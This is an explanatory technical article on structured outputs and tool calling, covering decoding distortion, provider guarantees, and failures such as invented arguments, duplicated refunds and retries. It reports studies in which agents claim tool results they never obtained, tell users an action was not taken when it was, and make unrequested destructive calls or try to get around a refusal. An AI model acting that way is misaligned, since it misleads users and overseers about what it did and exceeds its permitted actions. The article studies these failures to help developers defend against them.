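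*AdapTrack* (2025) defines decoding as undistorted if it preserves the model's probability ratio between any two valid outputs. For "other" and "damaged", that ratio is 60 to 1, but masking changes it to 2 to 3.

Letting the model generate freely and discarding invalid outputs satisfies the condition. This takes an average of 2.7 attempts in the late-parcel example, but would take an average of 1,000 if only one output in a thousand were valid.

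Park and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024, grammar-aligned decoding, which weights each token by the probability that a continuation from there will end in a valid output. In the example, the weights are 0.01 for `d` and 0.9 for `other`, which gives the correct 1.6%. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that an exact weight is difficult to compute because it requires a sum over all possible continuations. Park and colleagues instead estimate it from a bank of earlier samples, so the accuracy of the correction depends on how well the bank covers the valid outputs.

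Other methods also require extra computation. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes one that repeatedly revises valid outputs until their distribution approaches the undistorted one. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that allows some distortion to use much less computation, and reports results on practical tasks comparable to those of undistorted methods.

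The simplest fix for the shop is to change the schema. If "late" is one of the listed reasons, the model can write the value it would have chosen anyway, and the output will be valid. Where a developer cannot predict the values, a free-text field keeps the model from having to pick one that is wrong.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google guarantee

OpenAI announced the feature in 2024 in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, and Anthropic followed with a public beta in November 2025. In OpenAI's own evaluation, as reported by the customer-service software company Kommunicate, GPT-4o with structured outputs followed complex schemas 100% of the time, compared with less than 40% for older models without the feature. Both the model and the decoding differed, so the comparison does not measure the effect of masking alone.

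With `strict` set to `true`, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the tool name is always one of those available and the arguments always follow the schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Function calling*, the guide for its Gemini models, make similar promises. The conditions differ:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that guarantees the schema | `strict: true` | `strict: true` | Mode `ANY`, or `VALIDATED` (a preview) |
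| If the developer sets nothing | Depends on the interface; may be best effort | Best effort | Mode `AUTO`, without a stated guarantee |
| Optional fields | The model must write every field, but a value can be `null` | The model can omit them; at most 24 per request | The model can omit them |
| `minimum` and `maximum` | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Not supported | Supported for structured outputs |

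Google's `ANY` mode also forces the model to call a tool every time, which would not suit a support agent that sometimes only has to answer a question. `VALIDATED` mode allows either a tool call or ordinary text.

OpenAI's strict mode won't accept the refund schema as written. The `note` field has to be in the `required` list and allow `null`, so that the model can write `"note": null` when it has nothing to add. The shop's server would reject that value under the original schema, so the developer also has to change the server's schema or have the harness remove the `null`.

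Anthropic's service does not accept the 500-euro limit in a schema. The company's *Structured outputs* states that a request with `minimum`, `maximum` or `minLength` returns an error. Most of its SDK helpers remove such keywords from the schema and add them to the field's description, which can guide the model but does not enforce the limit. Some helpers check the response against the original schema afterwards, but at least one TypeScript helper does not. The shop should therefore keep the complete schema on its server, whatever version it sends to the model.

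Neither company lists `if` and `then` among its supported keywords. A developer can instead use `anyOf` to express the rule about notes, as a choice between a refund with a listed reason and a refund with the reason "other" and a note. OpenAI does not allow `anyOf` at the top level of a schema, so this choice would have to go inside a field.

A schema written for one provider can also exceed another's limits. Developers who use OpenAI often give optional fields a second type, `null`. Anthropic allows at most 16 parameters with several types across all strict tools in a request, because they make compilation require exponentially more computation. It also allows at most 20 strict tools and stops compiling after 180 seconds. It advises using strict mode first for the tools where a violation would cause serious problems, which for the shop would be `issue_refund` and `set_delivery_address`.

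Compilation delays the first request with a new schema. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but changing the schema or the set of tools requires a new one. A harness could write a schema for each customer, for instance by replacing the pattern for order numbers with an `enum` of the customer's own three orders, so that the model could not name anyone else's. Nearly every customer would then require a new compilation. Anthropic also forbids protected health information in schemas, which it caches separately from messages, so a pharmacy could not list a patient's prescriptions this way.

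Google has expanded its schema support over time, and *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* lists `anyOf`, `$ref`, `minimum` and `maximum` among the additions. Schema Gateway's *Gemini structured output guide*, which promotes a product for converting schemas between providers, warns that Gemini can ignore unsupported properties instead of returning an error. If so, a developer might believe that a limit is in force when it is not. The developer can test this by sending the model a request for a refund above the limit.

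Engines that developers run themselves also have gaps. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp, XGrammar and the OpenAI and Gemini services on about 10,000 real-world schemas. It measured the range of constraints each framework covers, its speed and its output quality. Real schemas were very difficult for both the frameworks and the models. The results predate Google's additions and the newest engines, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing a framework now.

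### Where the guarantee lapses

Strict mode does not always apply, even when a developer requests it. If the developer leaves out the `strict` setting, OpenAI's Responses interface tries to make the schema strict and falls back to best effort if it cannot. The response then contains `strict: false`, which the harness can check. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface uses best effort by default. With a fine-tuned model, strict mode does not apply when the model makes several calls in one turn.

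The model can refuse a request for safety reasons, and a refusal doesn't have to follow the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks the response with the stop reason `refusal` but still returns a success status code, so a harness that checks only the status code may try to read the refusal as data.

Output can also end too early. An exact engine guarantees that a completed output fits the grammar, but not that the model will finish before the length limit. Suppose the limit cuts off a `send_email` call in the middle of the body. Some lenient parsers would add the missing quotation mark and brace, making the call schema-valid, and the customer would receive half an email. The harness should therefore check the stop reason before it parses a call, and discard the call if it was truncated.

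Constraints can cause a model to run into the output limit. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who called failures in this mode "rarer but more catastrophic". A model can get stuck producing technically valid text without ever closing the object, while the developer waits and pays for every token. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* reports similar endless repetition with JSON schemas, more often in smaller models. Setting a maximum length on free-text fields would limit the damage where the provider supports it.

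Anthropic lists one more exception, which produces no warning. The model may change the capitalisation of an `enum` value, usually in a word after a space. If the shop adds the reason "not delivered", the model might write "not Delivered". Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing these values.

OpenAI also warns that a model may invent values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it. For this reason, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of values as well as compliance with the schema.

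### The dispute over reasoning quality

Some researchers have found that models reason less well when they must answer in a fixed format. The best-known study is *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024). According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the study tested several models with JSON, XML and YAML and found that format instructions significantly reduced reasoning performance, and that stricter constraints reduced it more.

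*Capacity, Not Format* cites a 2026 study that casts doubt on such results. The study used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Some of the earlier losses may have had other causes, since a simple comparison does not isolate the format if the free-form and JSON prompts differ in other ways.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requiring structured output reduced reasoning and writing performance in every open-weight model tested, while recent closed models resisted the effect. Most of the loss appeared when the prompt asked for the format, and enforcing it with constrained decoding made little further difference.

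This is compatible with the distortion described above. A model asked for JSON already gives most of its probability to valid tokens, so the mask changes little. Distortion becomes serious when the schema excludes what the model was about to write, as in the case of the late parcel. The two problems need different remedies, because even a perfect correction for the mask's distortion would not recover accuracy already lost to the prompt.

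The effect depends on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* found that the same prompting technique can be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weaker ones. But in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, constraints that matched the target code helped the small Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

Two remedies recovered most of the lost accuracy in tests by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick. The model can answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format in a second pass, or it can use extended thinking to reason at length before the structured part of the same response. Rewording the prompt was not enough. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes a similar remedy for distortion, in which the model writes a draft before the constrained output.

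Many agents already work this way. Anthropic's grammars do not apply to the model's thinking, so the support agent can work out whether the customer is entitled to a refund before any constraint takes effect. The risk is greater for a small open-weight model that writes the call immediately. A second pass would help it, but would slow the reply and use more tokens.

The order of the fields matters too, because the model writes them one after another. If `amount_cents` comes before the explanation field, the amount is already fixed when the model writes the explanation. OpenAI's output follows the order in the schema, while Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation comes after a required amount even if the developer listed it first. Making the explanation required keeps it in place. Anthropic advises asking only for a short explanation, because a field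 that requests step-by-step reasoning can lead the model to refuse.

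## Calls that are malformed, invented or valid but wrong

Constrained decoding can guarantee that a refund call has the right form, but the call may still name the wrong order. An agent can also fail by making no call. The table separates seven kinds of failure, because a schema check catches only some of them.

| Kind | Example from the shop | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | `amount_cents` is `"39 euros"` | Yes |
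| Call to a non-existent tool | The model calls `cancel_order`, which the shop does not offer | Yes, because no tool has that name |
| Invented value | The customer gives no order number and the model writes A-10317 | Only if the value breaks a rule such as `pattern` |
| Real but wrong value | The model refunds the customer's other order, A-10428 | No |
| Needless call | The customer asks about opening hours and the model calls `get_order` | No |
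| Missing call | The model estimates the price of the lamp without calling `get_order` | No, because there is no call to check |
| Fabricated tool use | The model writes "I have refunded your order" without calling `issue_refund` | No, because there is no call to check |

A value is invented if nothing in the context supports it, so A-10317 is invented even if the shop happens to have an order with that number. A real but wrong value has a source, such as the customer's order history, but is the wrong one for this call. A database lookup can catch an invented number that doesn't exist, but not A-10428, which belongs to a real order. Researchers often use "hallucinated calls" for both invented values and calls to non-existent tools.

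Missing calls and fabricated tool use can occur together. If the agent tells the customer that such lamps usually cost about 40 euros, a call to `get_order` is missing. If it instead says that it checked the order and that the customer paid 40 euros, the call is still missing, and the agent has also fabricated tool use.

Other classifications cover the whole run. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort agent failures by whether they occur in the reasoning, control flow (such as endless loops) or action. Assigning a failure to a category from the logs is difficult, and GPT-5.1, the best model they tried on its own, reached only 18.15% accuracy.

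### How one wrong argument affects the answer

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested what happens when a call is valid but one of its arguments is wrong. Gurram re-scored 33,583 traces (logs of agents' runs) from 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can replay a call to determine what the agent should have reported.

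Gurram's validator checks whether the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, left the data in the right state and reported values that came from the correct results. Its replays reproduced all 10,396 logged results that it could recompute. The validator disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 18 of 85 traces. The replayed results supported the validator in 16 of these cases, and the other two were ambiguous. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, not the correct values.

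In the main experiment, software intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still satisfied the schema, such as Manchester instead of London or another patient's number. The same model also did the same task without the change. Across 1,085 such pairs of runs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it.

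That average includes many runs in which the change could do little harm, because the agent called no tool or its calls failed validation. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and none failed validation, the error rate rose by 44.7 percentage points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats this larger figure as descriptive, because the pairs were selected by what happened after the change.

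In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In nearly all of those 157, the model had originally written the correct argument itself. A model that chooses a wrong argument on its own, such as the wrong city for a weather report, may have even less reason to doubt the result.

A panel of three language models, used as judges, estimated an increase of only 2.5 points on the same pairs. They compared each answer with a stored reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task but omits the temperature. The judges marked about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the changed argument, so they missed most of its effect. A shop that evaluates its agent only by reading the replies has the same problem, because "Your refund of 39 euros is on its way" looks correct whichever order the agent refunded.

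These error rates come from older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from a prompt that listed the tools without their parameter schemas, so they do not describe current agents. When Gurram added the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The experiment also inserted the wrong arguments deliberately, so it shows how such an error reaches the answer but does not measure how often models make one.

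### Results reported without a call

Gurram also counted how often agents reported a tool's result without executing any call. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

The harness caused much of the problem. It let a model write an action and a final answer in the same output. When an output contained both, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action, so the answer contained whatever result the model had expected. Among the commercial models, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with its native function calling.

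Fabrication can make a model look better than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 94% of its ordinary runs, yet matching words in its answers gave a score of 63.4% correct, while the validator gave 5.6% on the same traces. Wrong arguments also seemed to have almost no effect on the model, because it rarely made a call that the experiment could alter.

Gurram suggests using native function calling, stopping the model's output after an action, or rejecting an answer that follows an unexecuted action. Some risk remains with native function calling because a model can write text and a call in one response. If the support agent writes "I have refunded your order" next to a call to `issue_refund`, the harness should hold the text until the refund succeeds.

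A related failure occurs when a call runs but returns nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool and then gave it an unusable result. Under a prompt resembling those of deployed agents, the model asserted a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for withholding a value in 14.1% of responses.

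The rate depended almost entirely on whether the result was marked as an error. No response was of this kind when the result had `status: error`, but 45.3% were when it had `status: ok` and its value was replaced by `[REDACTED]`. Requiring the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer reduced the overall rate to 0.87%. Telling it to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%.

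An agent can report failures honestly without becoming less useful. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report three rates of fabricated detail after tool failures: 28.3%, 14.3% and 0.8%. As fabrication fell, the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

### Error rates in newer models

The best-known benchmark for tool calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Its simplest tests compare one call with a reference. Its multi-turn tests run a whole conversation against simulated services and compare the resulting state with the expected one. Patil et al. (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, found that leading models were very good at single-turn calls but struggled with memory, dynamic decision-making and long tasks.

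Small models can do well on basic calls but poorly when a function or value is missing. In *TOUMAII* (2026), IBM's Granite 4.1 3B scored 87% on basic call tests, but 20% on conversations where a function is missing at first and 18% on those where a value is missing.

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) has the newest multi-turn results for commercial models. Kovalenko and Redchych had 100 dollars to spend on these models, so they ran two Claude models and left out the larger Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

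| BFCL multi-turn tests | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has everything it needs | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| A function is missing until a later turn | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| A value is missing until a later turn | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| The context is very long | 66.0% | 46.5% |

Liu and Han (2026) point out in *Asking Earns Nothing* that BFCL does not score the turn where the information is missing, so a model neither loses points for guessing on that turn nor gains them for asking. If the model asks again later, the scripted user doesn't answer, and the model may fail the whole conversation for not making a call. Sonnet's score of 55.5% therefore does not mean that it invented a value in the other 44.5% of conversations.

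Liu and Han therefore scored the skipped turn themselves. They found 223 requests that would change data and that the benchmark includes twice, once complete and once with a function or value removed. GPT-5.4 tried to change data on 83.4% of the complete requests and 22% of the incomplete ones. The other six models did so on 33% to 48% of the incomplete requests. Some of these attempts were reasonable, such as when a model copied a file and deleted the original because the tool for moving it was missing.

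Calls to non-existent tools were rare in the 343 attempts on incomplete requests. Five used the name of the removed function, and the rest used other tools that could change data. However, Kovalenko and Redchych found 464 calls to non-existent functions in 4,388 older conversations from six models. Strict mode prevents such calls, but a model can still choose an unsuitable tool that exists.

Calling an unsuitable tool can do more harm than calling one that doesn't exist, because the call runs. Kovalenko and Redchych found that models often called a destructive function instead when the one they needed was missing. In the shop, an agent without a `cancel_order` tool might issue a refund while the parcel is still on its way. When the researchers also counted conversations with unrequested destructive calls or duplicated changes as failures, Sonnet's score on the missing-function tests fell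 from 66.5% to 55.5%.

Most of Sonnet's extra calls only read data. In the 200 conversations where it had everything it needed, it made 459 read calls beyond those in the reference solutions. Some may have been sensible checks, and none repeated an earlier read unless something had changed. They still cost money, since steps consisting only of extra calls used 15.7% of the input tokens.

BFCL also tests for needless calls by including requests that none of the available tools fits. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) correctly declined to call a tool on 69.6% of the standard requests of this type, up from 36.3% for its predecessor.

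*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured needless and missing calls separately in 19 models. On 250 questions that required no tool, 17 of the models made a needless call at most 1.61% of the time, while two older Llama 3.1 models did so 78% and 98% of the time. Missing calls were much more common. On 750 questions that required a tool, Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate of missing calls, at 11.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no valid call 15.6% of the time.

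After a successful call, models in Soni's test invented details in at most 2.42% of the tasks, far below the 45.3% that Sethi and colleagues found for redacted results. Soni's tools returned usable values, so the models had fewer gaps to fill.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version the agent should complete and one where it should decline or ask. On pairs where they could do the first version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 responded correctly to a missing parameter 76%, 73% and 71% of the time. When the tools were insufficient, Gemini and Opus always declined, and GPT-5.5 declined 78% of the time. All three seem to detect a missing tool more reliably than a missing value.

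In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had not. A customer who is told this about a refund might request it again.

### Required fields and invented values

A required field can force a model to invent a value if it starts a call without the information it needs. Suppose a customer writes "my lamp is broken, please refund me" without giving an order number. Once the model starts a call to `issue_refund` in strict mode, it cannot write "unknown" or leave the field out, so it has to produce an order number that fits the required pattern. To avoid inventing one, it has to ask the customer before it starts the call.

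Models often call a tool even when none suits the request. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small fine-tuned model responded to such requests by calling the tool closest in topic and filling in arguments that the request did not contain. In its training data, every request on a tool's topic had been paired with a call to that tool. Researchers then added examples in which the tool matched the request's topic but not the function needed. This raised the model's score on BFCL's unsuitable requests from 75.0% to 89.6%, about its level before fine-tuning, but made it worse at asking for confirmation with unfamiliar tools.

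The prompt also affects how often a model acts without a required value. Liu and Han examined 184 turns where the user had left one out. GPT-5.4 attempted a change on 11.4% of them, and on 22.8% when the prompt told it to act directly and not ask questions. Yet its official BFCL score for these conversations rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, largely because it no longer went silent on later turns. An instruction to ask first reduced the rate of attempted changes for gemma-4-31B-it from 21.7% to 12.0%, while its official score barely changed. A developer who tunes a prompt to raise this score may therefore get an agent that guesses more often.

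These experiments show that models invent missing values, but they do not compare required fields with optional ones, so they cannot show how many values are invented because a field is marked `required`. Making `order_id` optional would also be a poor fix if the server then defaulted to the customer's latest order.

A better option is to let the field be `null` and have the server refuse to pay and return a message instructing the model to ask for the order number. This gives the model a valid way to indicate that it doesn't have the value, much as the status line did in Sethi and colleagues' tests.

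An argument can be wrong even when the model has the information it needs. *PluginEval* (2026) divides parameter errors into wrong dates and times, missing arguments and other wrong values. In the harder of its two test mixes, dates and times accounted for about half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameter errors. Validating against a schema can confirm that a date has the form `2026-12-05`, but not that it is the day a customer meant by "next Friday".

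### Does reasoning training produce more invented calls?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that training small open models to reason before they act made such guesses more common. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. An LLM judge counted how often the model made up a tool or its output, or misused the irrelevant tool.

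| Model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before the added training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| The same, trained to use tools without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| The same, trained to reason and then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B version trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
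| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Both kinds of added tool training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, without any tools, also raised the hallucination rates, so the effect cannot come only from practising tool calls. Yin and colleagues also found that the model followed instructions about as well as before. Its BFCL multi-turn score rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in hallucinations.

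The model trained with written reasoning also learned the task much better, raising its reward from 0.22 to 0.45, while the model trained without it reached 0.28. Some of the difference in hallucination may therefore come from how much the training changed each model, rather than from the reasoning itself.

The test with no tools is also somewhat artificial because its requests name a tool and tell the model to use it. A harness would reject a call to that tool, but it could not stop the model from making up the tool's output in a reply.

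Telling the trained model not to use tools it did not have reduced its hallucination rate in that test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses reduced it to 55.8%, but also lowered the model's reward for legitimate tool use from 0.45 to 0.34. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) interprets the result as a failure of calibrated abstention, meaning the model has not learned when to decline. If so, training should reward a model for declining when the right tool is missing, as well as for completing tasks.

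Later work suggests that longer reasoning alone does not cause more hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models, but GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% both without reasoning and at its highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.0% at its high setting.

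These two benchmarks make it seem less likely that raising an agent's reasoning setting will greatly increase its invented calls, but they do not refute Yin and colleagues, because neither tests tool calls. The strongest evidence for the reasoning trap concerns how developers train a model, and comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on single-step tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a small model for tool use should test it on requests it cannot fulfil.

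### Stricter formats leave the silent errors

The validator rejects a malformed call, and the harness can log the failure. A valid call with the wrong order number runs like any other, so stricter formats prevent malformed calls but not this kind of error.

Suppose 1,000 refund calls include 30 malformed ones and 10 with a valid but wrong amount. Strict mode removes the 30 malformed calls, cutting the error rate from 4% to 1%. Without strict mode, those calls would have failed before any money moved, but every remaining error sends a wrong refund. There may be more than 10 wrong refunds, since masking can turn a call that would have failed into a valid but wrong one, as with the late parcel. Strict mode is still worth using, but a log without validation errors is not evidence that the refunds are correct.

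Gurram tested a monitor that stopped a run after its second validation or tool error. It stopped 3.2% of 374 runs with a wrong but valid argument and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the wrong argument, so it could not detect wrong arguments. When the harness gave the model the parameter schemas, most malformed calls disappeared and the monitor had few errors to detect.

A model may ignore evidence of a problem in a tool's result. Some tasks in AgentAbstain have a problem that the agent can discover only by using its tools, such as two records that contradict each other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that in 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the evidence in a tool result and continued anyway.

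Detecting silent errors requires comparing the call with something outside it. Gurram suggests checking that arguments, such as a city or patient, match the user's request. In a trial, this check separated altered runs from normal ones, though partly because of how the experiment altered them. The shop's harness could require the order number in a refund call to appear in the customer's message or list of orders. This would stop most invented numbers, but a customer who bought two lamps could still get a refund for the wrong one. To prevent that, the agent could name the item and order date and ask the customer to confirm them before calling `issue_refund`.

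## Error messages, retries and duplicated effects

A model can often correct a refund call that the server rejected, but only if it receives the reason for the rejection. A call that gets no response is harder to handle, because the refund may have gone through.

### The two error channels in MCP

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers report failures in two ways. A protocol error means that the request was unacceptable, for example because it was malformed or named a tool that does not exist. It arrives as an error code in place of a result, and the client software handles it. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result, with text for the model and the field `isError` set to `true`. It covers failures such as an unreachable payment service, a value out of range or a refund that breaks the shop's rules. Under the current MCP specification, clients should pass tool execution errors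 to the model. They may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to recover from those.

The boundary between protocol errors and tool execution errors used to be unclear. Model Context Protocol (2024), the first revision, listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, so a developer whose tool received a date in the past could have reported it as either.

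The proposal SEP-1303 settled the question. Its author, fredericbarthelet (2025), in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, used the example of a flight-booking tool that takes a departure date. A JSON Schema can check that the date has the form dd/mm/yyyy, but not that it lies in the future, so the server's code has to check that. The proposal compares two ways of reporting the failure:

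| | As a protocol error | As a tool execution error |
|---|---|---|
| Date the model sends in August 2025 | 12/12/2024 | 12/12/2024 |
| Message from the server | "Invalid params" | "Dates must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025" |
| The model's next call | Another past date | 12/12/2025 |

The longer message works because it supplies today's date, which the model lacked. According to fredericbarthelet, the code editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when users gave only a day and month, and made the same failing call three times. The proposal gives no other measurements. The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification adopted the change and lists all input validation errors as tool execution errors.

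### What an error message should contain

*Handling errors*, Model Context Protocol's guide to its Python kit, uses one question to decide whether the model should see an error: "could a smarter model have avoided this?" If so, the model should see it. This includes errors caused by a wrong order number, but not those caused by a client that lacks a feature the tool needs. The question fits timeouts badly, since no model could have avoided them, but the guide rightly sends those to the model too.

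The TypeScript kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, includes a tool that looks up notes. If the model requests a note called "drafts", the tool returns `No note with id "drafts". Known ids: welcome`, and the model can then choose a note that exists. The shop's `get_order` should not list every known order number, because that would show customers each other's order numbers. It could list only the orders of the customer in the chat.

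A tool also has to mark its errors as errors. If the refund function returns "payment service unavailable" as a normal result, the model receives that text as the tool's answer. The tests by Sethi and colleagues showed that an unusable result without an error status can lead a model to make up an answer.

For a mutating tool, the message should also make clear whether the effect took place, because `isError` does not. The Python kit turns an unexpected crash into the bare text "Error executing tool issue_refund" and keeps the details in the server's log, since they could expose its internals. If the function crashed after the bank accepted the payment, the model reads about a failure although the customer has the money. A refused refund could produce this result instead:

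```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "No money was sent. Order A-10482 has 2900 cents left to refund, but this call asked for 3900. An employee refunded 1000 cents earlier."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

The model can now write a correct call or explain the situation to the customer.

A good error message can still lead to a valid but wrong call. The shop's schema requires a note when the reason is "other". A model that reads "note is required" can add a note, or it can change the reason to "damaged", which avoids the requirement.

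### How well models recover

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, tested how models react to errors. They took correct runs from two benchmarks, inserted an error at a random step and scored what each of 14 models did next. Some errors were mistakes that models typically make, such as using the wrong tool or argument, while others came from outside the model, such as a lost connection or a missing permission. GPT-4o had the best overall score, 69 out of 100.

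GPT-4o scored 80 for correcting arguments after an error typical of models. Models generally did worse when the error produced no message. When the inserted mistake was a call to an unsuitable tool with valid arguments, the tool returned a normal-looking result and models often ignored the problem. Huang and colleagues cite *Tools Fail* (2024), a paper on detecting faulty tools, for such silent errors.

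When a service was down, the best response was to retry a few times, then skip the step or ask the user. GPT-4o scored 92 for stopping after repeated failures, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56. Models that did not recognise the error made the same call more than three times, and some gave the user a false answer instead of asking for guidance. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are little help in choosing a model now.

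Rule-based checks can help even if the model never reads an error message. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) split a long list of tools into small groups and had the model write a candidate call for each group. A validator discarded calls with an unknown tool name, wrong argument names or wrong types. The model then chose again from the tools whose calls had passed.

When the small model Qwen2.5-3B had 20 tools to choose from, this procedure raised its accuracy on single-step BFCL tests from 53.5% to 64.8%. Without the validator, accuracy was 52.2%, so the other steps did not improve accuracy on their own. The "retry" is a fresh choice from a shorter list, so the result supports validating calls before execution but does not measure how well models use feedback.

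Recent models rarely repeat an effect after a clear error. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox called LIMBO with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with various faults. When the service returned an unambiguous error, such as a rate limit, an outage or a renamed field, agents repeated an effect in 0.4% of episodes.

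Another risk is that the model tries to get around a refusal. Models in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests did something similar when a function was missing. If a refund is refused, the shop's agent might try to edit the payments table through `run_sql`. An error message can include an instruction to stop, but only the database account's permissions can prevent the edit.

### A refund whose reply gets lost

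Suppose the shop's agent refunds the broken lamp and the network fails at a bad moment:

1. The model calls `issue_refund` for 3900 cents on order A-10482.
2. The payment server sends 39 euros to the customer's card.
3. The connection breaks before the server's reply arrives.
4. The harness stops waiting and returns "request timed out" to the model.
5. The model calls `issue_refund` again, and the server sends another 39 euros.

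The customer now has 78 euros in refunds for a lamp that cost 39. A server that limits total refunds to the price paid would block the second payment. It would not block a repeated partial refund of 15 euros for a scratched lamp, because the two payments total only 30.

A timeout shows only that the harness stopped waiting. The Model Context Protocol specification assigns no error code to a timeout raised inside a client, and states that developers should make sure it cannot be mistaken for a server response.

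MCP's July 2026 revision also removed the ability to resume a broken response stream. According to its change list, the request is lost and the client must send it again with a new request ID. The server therefore cannot use the ID to recognise the repeat. MCP's *Streamable HTTP* requires servers to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and recommends that they stop work as soon as practical, but stopping does not reverse a payment already made. A client that automatically resends every lost request could therefore pay the customer twice.

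Checking the order before retrying seems the obvious solution, but an empty result does not prove that the refund failed. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three possible histories behind a timeout followed by a status check that finds nothing. For the lamp, the number of refunds in the end would be:

| What happened to the original request | Retry with the original idempotency key | Retry with another key or none | No retry |
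|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and will never run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still running and will succeed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It succeeded, but the status data is out of date | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a unique identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request. Without one, no choice gives exactly one refund in every case.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within ten minutes if the original request never ran, which means it must send another request in that time. Now suppose the original request is slow and will run after eleven minutes. Every check before then returns the same empty result, so the agent still sends another request, and both payments go through. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can take.

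LIMBO's results match the proof. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were told to do everything exactly once. When the original call had already run and only the reply was lost, they checked before retrying and repeated an effect in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still pending and ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they repeated an effect in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, which produces no error, the figure was 74%.

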